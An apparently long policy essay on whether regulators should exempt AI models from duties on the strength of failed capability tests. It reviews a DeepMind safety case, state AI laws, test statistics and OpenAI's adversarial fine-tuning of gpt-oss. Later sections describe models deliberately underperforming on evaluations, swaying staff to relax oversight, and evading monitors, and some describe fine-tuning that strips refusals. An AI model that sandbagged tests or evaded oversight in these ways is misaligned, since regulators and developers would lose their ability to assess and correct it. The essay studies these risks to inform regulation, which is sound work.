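A regulator would need all of this information to write a licence. Licensing a model for use by a few researchers is very different from licensing it to maintain Google's cloud servers, even if its test scores are the same.

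### Was the theory behind the tests right?

DeepMind set out to show only that Gemini lacked at least one of two abilities, expert stealth or basic situational awareness. The reviewers thought the model should have to lack both. A model without situational awareness could learn what it needed from its instructions or from a file someone gave it. A model with poor stealth could persuade staff to relax oversight, or carry out a series of actions that each looked harmless.

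This objection makes a large difference to the risk. In the earlier invented example, the model had a 10 per cent chance of having the stealth and an independent 20 per cent chance of having the awareness. The chance that it had both was 2 per cent, while the chance that it had at least one was 28 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.8).

The reviewers also looked for cases in which people caused severe harm under ordinary oversight without unusual stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, a bad change got past ordinary checks and reached a powerful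 system.

The Knight Capital loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion minimum, which weakens that example. Both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with models that cause harm on purpose. But if a careless update can do billions of dollars of damage, a deliberate one that looks routine presumably can too. DeepMind supported its claim about oversight with a short comparison to human employees and no worked examples, so the CrowdStrike case alone is a serious problem for that claim.

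The power-grid developer relies on a similar theory, that an attacker needs at least an apprentice's skill to cause serious damage. A regulator could test that theory in the same way, by asking whether anyone less skilled has ever caused such damage.

### Weighing the scores

The reviewers judged each test result by asking how much more likely it would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They answered in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective, but some invented numbers show the reasoning. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a model lacks expert stealth, and a model without it would fail the tests 95 per cent of the time. If a model with expert stealth would fail only 10 per cent of the time, a failure raises the probability that the model lacks it to about 90 per cent. If the tasks are so unlike real work that a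 model with expert stealth would fail half the time, a failure raises that probability to only about 66 per cent.

The reviewers thought that two of DeepMind's five stealth tasks gave the claim real support. One required the model to cover its tracks, and the other to get forbidden content past a monitoring system. A third required a long strategy, so a model might fail it through bad planning rather than a lack of stealth. The other two counted weakly against the claim. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time.

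DeepMind's eleven situational awareness tests amounted to about three distinct ones. Nine checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, and the other two involved a broken tool and information in log files. Most of the tests also took place in a single session, but a deployed model might learn about its situation over weeks of work.

The reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claims that Gemini did not reliably show expert stealth or situational awareness on DeepMind's tasks. They found only weak support for the claims that it lacked these abilities in forms that could lead to harm in deployment, and a licence would have to rest on those claims.

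### The product and the process

The reviewers wrote three counter-cases. In the first, they collect their doubts about the tests and add that DeepMind relied almost entirely on testing. Conventional safety cases also use formal analysis, operating experience, the reasoning behind the design and independent assessment. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming on the tests.

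The second counter-case challenges DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. The company did not say who reviewed the model's work, how fast they could intervene or who could shut it down. DeepMind had itself admitted doubts about oversight, and the team adds that people who check a model's work get tired or come to trust the machine. If AI helps to write the monitoring software, it may weaken the oversight that the argument depends on. This counter-case does not affect an inability argument that assumes no oversight, such as the power-grid developer's.

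The third applies to almost any case built on test scores. It distinguishes product assurance, which is evidence about the model itself, from process assurance, which is evidence about how people build, test and maintain it. The reviewers describe four ways in which a case based only on the product can fail:

- The developer tests one version and releases another, because models change between major releases.
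- The testing software is faulty, or the model has interfered with it.
- Managers under commercial pressure overrule the safety staff or weaken the controls.
- The people running the tests lack the competence to do them properly, or work in a company where nobody reports mistakes.

A company's culture matters even when the company claims that its model is too weak to hurt anyone. If the model really is that weak, the company's neglect can't make it dangerous. But the regulator has only the company's word for the scores, so it needs to know whether the company tested the right version with working software and competent staff. The regulator should get this evidence before granting an exemption, because an exempt developer may no longer have to keep the records that would provide it.

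### How far the review goes

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. The company clarified the intent of its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Some of what the reviewers found missing may therefore exist inside the company. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. The model's official documentation cites the safety case, but DeepMind describes its wider approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers held the safety case to the standard for a deployment decision anyway.

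That standard is harsh for a research paper, which doesn't need a hazard log or a named person to accept the remaining risk, but it is the right one for judging whether such a case could support a licence. The reviewers say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not peculiar to DeepMind, and they did not claim that Gemini was dangerous. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, includes a warning that some systems turn out to be acceptably safe even though the argument for them has many gaps. If a developer has not proved its point, a regulator has enough reason to refuse an exemption but not to call the model a threat.

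### Paper safety

The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, following advice from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Leveson made one of the best-known criticisms of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She has suggested that they may do harm even if one ignores their cost. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), one of her main concerns is confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that something is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

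An inability case is especially vulnerable to confirmation bias. An engineer who expects a model to fail may stop improving the prompts once it does, but will check for a mistake if it unexpectedly succeeds. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

The loss of an RAF Nimrod shows how badly a safety case can fail. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave said the manufacturers had written the case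 without involving the engineers who maintained the aircraft. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40 per cent of the risks were still open, including the one that killed the crew.

A developer could easily assume that its model is "weak anyway" because its last three models were, and treat the tests as a formality. An outside adviser might not prevent this, since the Nimrod safety case had one, the defence company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave also complained that audits tended to check the process of producing a safety case instead of its substance. A regulator relying on process assurance could make the same mistake, confirming that a developer followed every procedure without noticing that its tests were too easy to fail.

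Haddon-Cave still wanted regulators to use safety cases. He called them "invaluable" when properly used, and wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the system. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", an idea that Feakins and colleagues say the defence ministry rejected. But of these proposals, only the change of name appears among the four rejected recommendations listed in *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by Britain's Military Aviation Authority. The government accepted the other 80 recommendations, in full or in principle.

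Defenders of safety cases answer Leveson that some of the criticism rests on false premises. One example, from Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, is the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry, but point out that nobody has shown whether most other safety activities work either. In *NYTimes* (2014), another mailing-list discussion, the safety engineer Peter Ladkin asked why, if this bias is such a big problem, assessors in civil aviation don't suffer badly from it.

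These are reasonable defences of safety cases in general, but they help inability cases less, because an inability case usually does come at the end, after the developer has trained the model and spent the money. Habli also co-wrote the 2026 paper with Feakins, so one of the people who defended the method against Leveson thinks AI developers are misusing it.

### Reports that don't support their claims

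The evaluation reports that AI companies publish have often been less explicit than DeepMind's safety case. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies usually gave the scores and stated that the model was not too dangerous, without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion.

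OpenAI reported four biology tests of its o3 model. The model did so well on the first that OpenAI said the test was nearing its ceiling, and it equalled or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, but did not say what score would have led it to conclude that they already could. DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the model's results with human performance. Anthropic stressed that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Claude Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 was too weak to be dangerous.

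Stein-Perlman's post also questions how hard the companies tried. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 per cent. DeepMind raised its score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow the model several attempts. Stein-Perlman notes that Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities. Meta's conclusion was therefore right, but its tests had not justified it. A regulator that judged the tests by that outcome would have trusted them again for the next model.

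Reports by outside evaluators are not always better. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Later that year, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared recent reports on chemical and biological risks with a published reporting standard and still recommended that developers be more open.

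These criticisms are about what companies chose to write down, and a licensing authority could change that by refusing any application that did not state in advance which score would count as dangerous, and why. Stein-Perlman himself thinks it should be easy for companies to explain how they interpret their results. Better elicitation and real accountability would take more effort.

### Three replies to the sceptics

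Supporters of inability cases can reply that they never promised a guarantee. Goemans and colleagues included defeaters in their template and declined to quantify the risk. This is a fair defence of their paper, but it does not help a developer who wants to use the template to get out of legal duties. If an argument's designers say it leaves serious doubts, the regulator has to decide what to do about those doubts.

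A better reply is that an explicit argument is easier to attack than an implicit one. The reviewers could find a flaw in DeepMind's theory about stealth because DeepMind had written the theory down. They could not have done the same with OpenAI's biology report, which gave no theory connecting the scores to the conclusion. The reviewers agree, and hope that other developers will publish their safety cases too. A complicated diagram could impress people more than it should, as Haddon-Cave warned. Even so, this is a good reason to require inability cases, though it doesn't show that a regulator should accept them.

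The third reply is that a demand for certainty would stop harmless models as well as dangerous ones. The reviewers want the rigour of a case to match the severity of the possible harm, people's exposure to it and how easily someone could control it. But every inability case of this kind concerns a catastrophe, so setting rigour by the feared harm would hold even GPT-2 to the strictest standard. The reviewers also want developers to quantify the remaining risk. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence in a safety argument would be trustworthy in practice. The reviewers themselves chose not to use numbers when they weighed DeepMind's evidence.

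This reply defeats the strictest version of the sceptics' view, but British safety law doesn't require certainty either. Operators must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable and, as Feakins and colleagues explain, may stop when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The principle is stricter for exemptions than a plain comparison of costs. In the earlier example, the duties cost $10 million, so an exemption made sense if the expected harm was below that amount. The law sets no figure for "grossly disproportionate" here, but suppose it means that the duties cost more than ten times the expected harm. The expected harm then has to be below $1 million. The chance of a $1 billion harm has to be below 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, and the chance of a $100 billion harm has to be below one in 100,000.

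An inability case for GPT-2 would succeed easily, because the conclusion that it can't carry out a complex attack hardly depends on the choice of tests. The power-grid developer's model is much harder to judge. It solved 9 challenges when apprentices averaged 20, but a mistake about the tests or the theory could account for that gap, and the sceptics have shown that such mistakes are common. For a model in that range, a low score may be useful evidence in an application, but it should not be the only ground for a licence or a full exemption.

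### What it costs to check

Independent review would reduce the risk of these mistakes, but it takes a lot of work. The DeepMind team spent four person-months on one round of comments, with no reply from the developer. If a regulator allowed two rounds for each decision and renewed each exemption twice a year, each model would take 16 person-months a year at the same rate. The Commission's 36 evaluators could review 27 models a year if they did nothing else.

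A regulator could probably review a safety case faster than this team did. Some of the reviewers were new to safety cases, and the team spent time reconstructing information that an applicant would have to provide. At least one reviewer noticed many of the main problems on a first reading. The team says that, with closer contact, it could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. A regulator could screen every application this way and save the full review for those that define their terms and state when they would stop being valid.

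Someone also has to pay the reviewers. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Few organisations could work on that basis for dozens of models a year. If developers paid for the reviews, they would have a reason to choose lenient reviewers, so it would be better for the regulator to collect a fee and choose the reviewers itself.

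There may not yet be enough qualified auditors to choose from. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that qualified outsiders examine both a company's systems and its practices, which would answer the objection to relying on the product alone. But it recommends only the first level of assurance for frontier AI in general and the second for the leading developers, and says that auditors are not technically ready for the higher levels. It also deals mainly with models whose weights stay private, so it would be less help to developers who publish their weights and therefore most need an inability argument.

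## The case for regulating developers or uses instead of model capability

Some critics think a model's weakness should make no legal difference, even if the power-grid developer could prove it beyond doubt. Some would regulate the company that built the model, and others would regulate what people do with it. A more practical objection is that a regulator may not be able to judge AI models one at a time, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges medicines.

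### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that duties apply to companies above a certain size, whatever their models can do. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. US law already treats many banks and insurers this way. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks than drug makers. A failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, while a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

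They object to compute thresholds for several reasons. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, could beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, but was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to have covered it. Models of this type also do better when they have more time to work on a question, and a count of training computation misses that. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count the computation used to generate training data or to repeat a run that crashed. If two states decided differently, the same model could be covered in only one of them.

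Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that dangerous capabilities would be a better trigger for regulation. Researchers disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and some may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. A company that owed duties only if it discovered a danger would have a reason not to look. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think it unwise to make the law apply only to models with certain capabilities, because the main purpose of regulation for now is to find out what these models can do.

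Incentives work differently with an exemption. The developer needs evidence to escape its duties, so it has a reason to test, but also a reason not to test very hard.

A more serious problem for inability cases is that two models may be dangerous together when neither is dangerous alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that lacks non-public knowledge about making biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has some of it. Each might pass an inability test for biological weapons. To rule out the combination, a red team would have to test the weak model alongside everything else the company has. Other risks don't come from a model at all. A company might let a foreign state steal a powerful training method, or hire someone who sabotages its security.

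### What a weak model would owe

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe possible duties ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. They don't recommend a particular set, and say they may disagree with each other about the details. In one of their examples, a company regularly reports whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or deploying, and how it looked for them. Between reports, it discloses any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm. It also keeps an up-to-date public document on how its public models should behave.

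Suppose the power-grid developer spends $2 billion a year on research. It would have to include its weak model in the regular report and in the document on behaviour. It probably wouldn't have to report the release separately, because the model is no more advanced than what the company already has. The failed hacking exercises would therefore save the company some work, but the scheme would still apply to it. If the company later found that the model was better at hacking than it had thought, it would say so in its next report, and the regulator would have no exemption to revoke. But if the developer spent only $50 million a year, it would have none of these duties, however good the model was at hacking.

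Regulating the company also weakens the economic argument for exempting a model. In the earlier example, the duties cost $10 million, so an exemption made sense if the chance of a $1 billion harm was below 1 per cent. A company that already has security staff and a reporting system might pay only $200,000 more to cover one extra model, so exempting that model would make sense only if the chance was below 0.02 per cent. This reasoning works less well when a duty is expensive for each model or prevents the developer from publishing its weights.

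### Approving models like medicines

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine approval regulation, in which a company must test a product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. They ask whether the conditions that make this workable for medicines also exist for advanced AI, and mostly find that they don't yet. They take no position on whether it is the best way to regulate medicines.

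One condition is a clearly defined product. A molecule is the same in every patient, so the FDA can combine results from thousands of people. An AI model's risks can change when someone fine-tunes it or puts it inside new software, and it is unclear how much change makes it a new product that needs approval. A permission for one version in one setting, like the power-grid developer's, deals with part of this problem but requires regulators to make many more decisions. An unreleased model also poses more danger than a failed drug left on a shelf, because a thief can run the model. For this reason, Carpenter and Ezell ask whether regulators would need to approve some training as well as the release.

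Drug regulators also know most of what can go wrong. Many medicines strain the liver, for example, and researchers have long measured that damage. With advanced AI, experts may be able to list the possible harms but not estimate their probabilities, which is called Knightian uncertainty. They may also fail to imagine a harm at all. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teams with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An inability case has the same weakness if its red team misses a strategy.

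The risks can also spread across borders. Carpenter and Ezell call them potentially "contagious", and think international agreement on rules matters far more for AI than for medicines. If one country refuses to license a model but another lets its developer publish the weights, the refusal will not protect anyone for long.

Even drug regulators struggle to make companies finish their tests after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further studies. A regulator that gives AI developers temporary permission on the promise of later tests should expect similar trouble, unless the permission lapses when the tests aren't done.

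Carpenter and Ezell still think approval could become workable. If training stays expensive, only a few companies will be able to build the most advanced models, and their large data centres will be hard to hide. Better tests would help too. Drug approval developed slowly. A 1906 US law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but review before sale came only in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that a drug works until 1962. In some fields, the FDA now approves most or all new drugs using surrogate endpoints, which are measurements such as tumour growth that stand in for illness and death.

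Proxy tasks play a role in an inability case similar to that of tumour shrinkage in cancer trials. Medical researchers can follow patients to see whether those whose tumours shrank lived longer, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted blackouts to show which hacking scores predict them.

Lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, could give regulators some of the experience they lack. Carpenter and Ezell admit that this gradual approach could fail if the worst harms occur before regulators have gained that experience.

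### Regulating use

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, objected to licensing for a different reason, the concentration of power. He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for advanced models and discussed licensing as a way to enforce them. He argued that a newcomer would need permission to build a model as good as the best existing ones, and established companies would have a strong incentive to influence the board that granted it. Employees of a few companies could then have full use of the most powerful models, while everyone else could use only restricted versions.

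Exempting weak models would only partly address this objection, because a newcomer would still need permission as soon as it caught up with the leading developers.

Howard also argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, just as nobody can guarantee that a pen will never be used to write a blackmail note. This is true of harm in general, but some specific harms can be ruled out. GPT-2, for example, is a general-purpose model but is far too weak to plan an attack on a power grid.

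Howard proposed regulating "usage, not development", since a model can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. Anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks first. A power company, for example, would have to show that its AI system was safe to connect to the grid. This rule is sensible, but a criminal who wanted to attack the grid would not comply with it. Against criminals, Howard relied on legal liability and on protecting the targets. He wrote that securing every machine that prints DNA would be a big job, but a smaller and less intrusive one than restricting all the world's computers.

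Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that some dangers arise before anyone outside the company uses the model. A model might learn to deceive its developer during training, and its eventual users would be unlikely to notice. They also think rules on use can burden far more people. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI systems that affect people's access to jobs and services. They think a business that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

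### What three states chose

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on advanced AI whose coverage depends on training computation and company size. In California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning by the developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

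All frontier developers must publish a basic report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of risks from internal use. Only large developers face the law's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

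Proof that a model is weak does not release a covered developer from any of these duties, but it may reduce the work they require. The framework must describe how the company applies safeguards "based on the results" of its own assessments of what a model can do. A company that finds a model too weak to cause a catastrophe may therefore decide that the model needs few safeguards. The company must still publish a summary of the assessment, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This is close to the idea of lighter duties, but no official has to agree that the model is weak before the company acts on its finding.

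SB 53 is also less entity-based than it first appears, because it covers only those of a large company's models that meet a compute threshold. According to a California Assembly committee, amendments raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. A small but capable model, like o1-mini in its day, would probably fall outside the law even if one of the world's largest AI companies released it.

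New York's law originally combined the same compute threshold with a minimum training cost of $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version adopts California's scope instead. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes exceptions for academic research at universities and for Empire AI, a public research consortium, but not for weak models.

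One part of the New York law resembles a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The statement must list the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but it doesn't require evidence about what the company's models can do, so an inability case would neither help a developer file it nor excuse the developer from filing.

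Illinois's governor signed the state's law, SB 315, in July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds are close to those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so it probably treats weak models the same way. It goes further by requiring a yearly independent audit of the developer's compliance. That requirement starts in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

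### The federal position

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Agencies therefore can't use that section as their authority for a licensing scheme, but the provision doesn't ban licensing, and Congress could still create a scheme by law.

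The same section defines the models it covers by what they can do. Federal agencies must develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer a model for this assessment. If it is covered, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

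The power-grid developer could use this scheme to ask for an official opinion on its model's hacking ability from testers it had not chosen. That would be better evidence than its own exercises, although outsiders couldn't examine classified tests. The opinion would not release the developer from any federal duty, because the scheme is voluntary. The White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies is also voluntary.

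### Large companies and small ones

A size rule has the advantage of being easy to apply. A state can check a company's revenue in its accounts, and the company usually knows before it starts training whether it will be covered. A company might try to stay below the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that other areas of law already treat companies under common control as one, and SB 53 does the same by counting affiliates' revenue.

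In *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), the physicist Steven Koonin argues that bank supervision works because banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that disliked its supervisor could more easily escape by moving abroad or publishing its models. Koonin would still require companies operating in the United States to keep records of their tests and incidents for a government body to inspect. He also doubts that safety tests would work as a condition of release, so an inability case would have little place in his scheme except as one of those records.

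The larger problem is that a company's size says little about what a particular model can do. Here are four invented cases:

| Model and developer | California and New York | $1 billion research trigger | Trigger based on hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, 2 × 10^26 operations, large company | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Skilled hacker, 5 × 10^25 operations, large company | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
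| Skilled hacker, 2 × 10^26 operations, start-up with little revenue | Basic duties, without the civil penalties | Not covered | Covered |
| Skilled hacker, 5 × 10^25 operations, start-up with little revenue | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

The first case wastes some of the large company's money, but not much if it already has the staff and systems. The last case is far more worrying, because both size rules fail to cover a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, which says that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need further legislation.

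Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a size rule would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many small developers, and say they do not have a very good answer to this problem. Strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They would instead spend heavily on protecting infrastructure, and keep the rules for large companies because the most advanced models would still pose their own risks. Those risks are a good reason for entity-based regulation, but they do not justify ignoring start-ups.

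### Letting capability add duties

In a footnote, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that the law could cover the start-up by imposing duties on any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, whatever the developer's size. They urge caution, because experts still disagree about which capabilities are highly dangerous and what would prove that a model has them. If a legislature added this trigger to a size rule, a large company would still be covered even if evidence showed that its model lacked these capabilities.

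This use of capability tests is easier to defend than an exemption, because a model's success on a test is stronger evidence than its failure. Missing a dangerous model also does less damage. The public is no worse off than under a size rule alone if the tests miss the start-up's hacking model, but if they miss a large company's hacking model and the regulator exempts it, the public loses the protection that the size rule would have given.

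But small developers would again have an incentive not to look for dangers, because they would have no obligations until someone found one. Other people would have to do some of the testing, which the European Commission's power to designate a model on its own initiative already allows for. Outside researchers can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, but only after the weights are published, when anyone may have a copy. To catch dangers in time, the law would have to require even small developers to run some basic tests before publishing the weights.

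## Does failing a test show that a model cannot do the task?

A regulator that grants exemptions based on failed tests needs to know how much repeated failures prove. Suppose the power-grid developer has its model attack a practice network 60 times, and the model fails every time.

### Sixty failures

The model's true success rate may still be above zero. To see how far above, a statistician asks how high the rate could be before 60 failures in a row became surprising. If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it fails all 60 with probability (1 − p)^60. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives an upper bound:

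p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below about 4.9 per cent. But an attacker can try repeatedly. At a success rate of 4.9 per cent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.951^50, or about 92 per cent. To show with the same confidence that this chance is below 5 per cent, the developer would need about 2,900 failures in a row.

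The model's true success rate could be lower than 4.9 per cent, and may well be zero, but 60 failures alone can't rule out that the model would eventually succeed if an attacker kept trying.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. If the developer ran six exercises ten times each, and the model misunderstood each exercise in the same way every time, the 60 failures count as only six, which gives an upper bound of 39 per cent on the share of such exercises that the model could do. A flaw common to all the attempts, such as a poor prompt or broken testing software, is worse, because another thousand attempts would have failed too.

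An attacker's attempts may also depend on one another, which helps the defender. A model that can break into only one network in 20 gains nothing by retrying the other 19. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) extended a curve fitted to the scores of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They calculated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. They thought this might be feasible for a well-funded attacker searching published code for flaws in private. Needing that many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

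### Trying harder

Repeating a test reduces the uncertainty due to chance, but it doesn't help if the evaluators were using the model badly. *Frontier Lag* (2026) says that a claim about ability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it leaves out how the testers elicited that ability. Models that fail with a bare prompt often succeed once they have tools and scaffolding, and better methods greatly raised one of Meta's hacking scores.

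The hacking template requires more effort when attackers are better equipped. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' safety policies partly on whether they match the effort to the attacker. It gave one policy 75 per cent for linking the effort to attackers' resources, and marked it down because the policy didn't specify those resources or how much computation the fine-tuning would use.

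The gpt-oss study did state a budget. It is also a rare public example of a company using an inability argument to justify publishing a model's weights. Developers of open-weight models had usually tested the version they released and reported how often it refused dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out that a determined attacker would modify the model. Before the release in August 2025, they tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

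The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least $1 million worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its abilities. They then used reinforcement learning to train one version on biology problems with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges with a browser and standard security tools.

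The threshold was the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. For comparison, Wallace and colleagues used o3, a stronger OpenAI model that the company had judged below High in both fields.

Training made a large difference in biology. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat an expert score of about 20 per cent. The trained version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

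Training hardly improved the model's hacking. Its gain on professional-level challenges was smaller than the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. Wallace and colleagues also built five simulated networks in which a hacker has to chain many steps together. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 got through any of them without hints. Other methods, such as training the model on successful attempts or having it choose the best of several next steps, never added more than four percentage points. The model mostly failed for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

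OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, even after this training. OpenAI then published the weights.

The argument about hacking is much stronger than the one about biology. The model failed completely on networks that Wallace and colleagues expected a professional to solve, and several different methods of elicitation made little difference. The biology argument is that the trained model was roughly as good as o3, which was below the threshold. But OpenAI had described its models at the time of o3 as "on the cusp" of helping novices create known threats, and by July 2025 it was treating a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. If OpenAI had slightly underestimated o3, both o3 and gpt-oss could have been over the threshold.

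OpenAI's second argument for publishing was that other open-weight models were already nearly as good at biology. Wallace and colleagues had not given those models the same training, so the comparison probably understated what attackers could already do. They also warned that a series of slightly better releases could eventually bring open-weight models to a dangerous level. Comparing models under California's bill could have let small increases add up in the same way.

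Their elicitation also had gaps. The training data was relatively small and included no examples of undiscovered flaws in real software, and the scaffolding was simple. They also did not put back the biology material that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. That may have mattered less than one would expect, since OpenAI's o4-mini, which had about twice as much biology in its training data, did about as well as gpt-oss on biology tests. This is some reassurance about attackers who might restore the material, but it also suggests that developers can't count on making a model ignorant of a subject by halving the training data on it.

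### Models that hide what they can do

All these methods assume that the model is trying to do well. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a system with very dangerous hacking abilities that deliberately does badly on the tests, so its developer classes it as a medium risk. The model might do this to pursue aims of its own, but in a licensing system the developer also has a motive to hide what the model can do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares this kind of concealment to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions from inspectors. A developer could also create the problem by accident if it tried to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only suppressed it.

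Researchers usually study sandbagging with models they have trained to hide an ability, so they know which ability to look for. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. On tasks that required a long answer, such as writing code, training the model on a single good example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Poor examples recovered less, even in large numbers. Without any good examples, reinforcement learning often worked but was less dependable.

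Later work exposed a weakness in reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI used for gpt-oss. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models built to resist reinforcement learning could keep their scores low throughout the process in an imitation of OpenAI's biology tests, but training on worked examples quickly recovered the ability.

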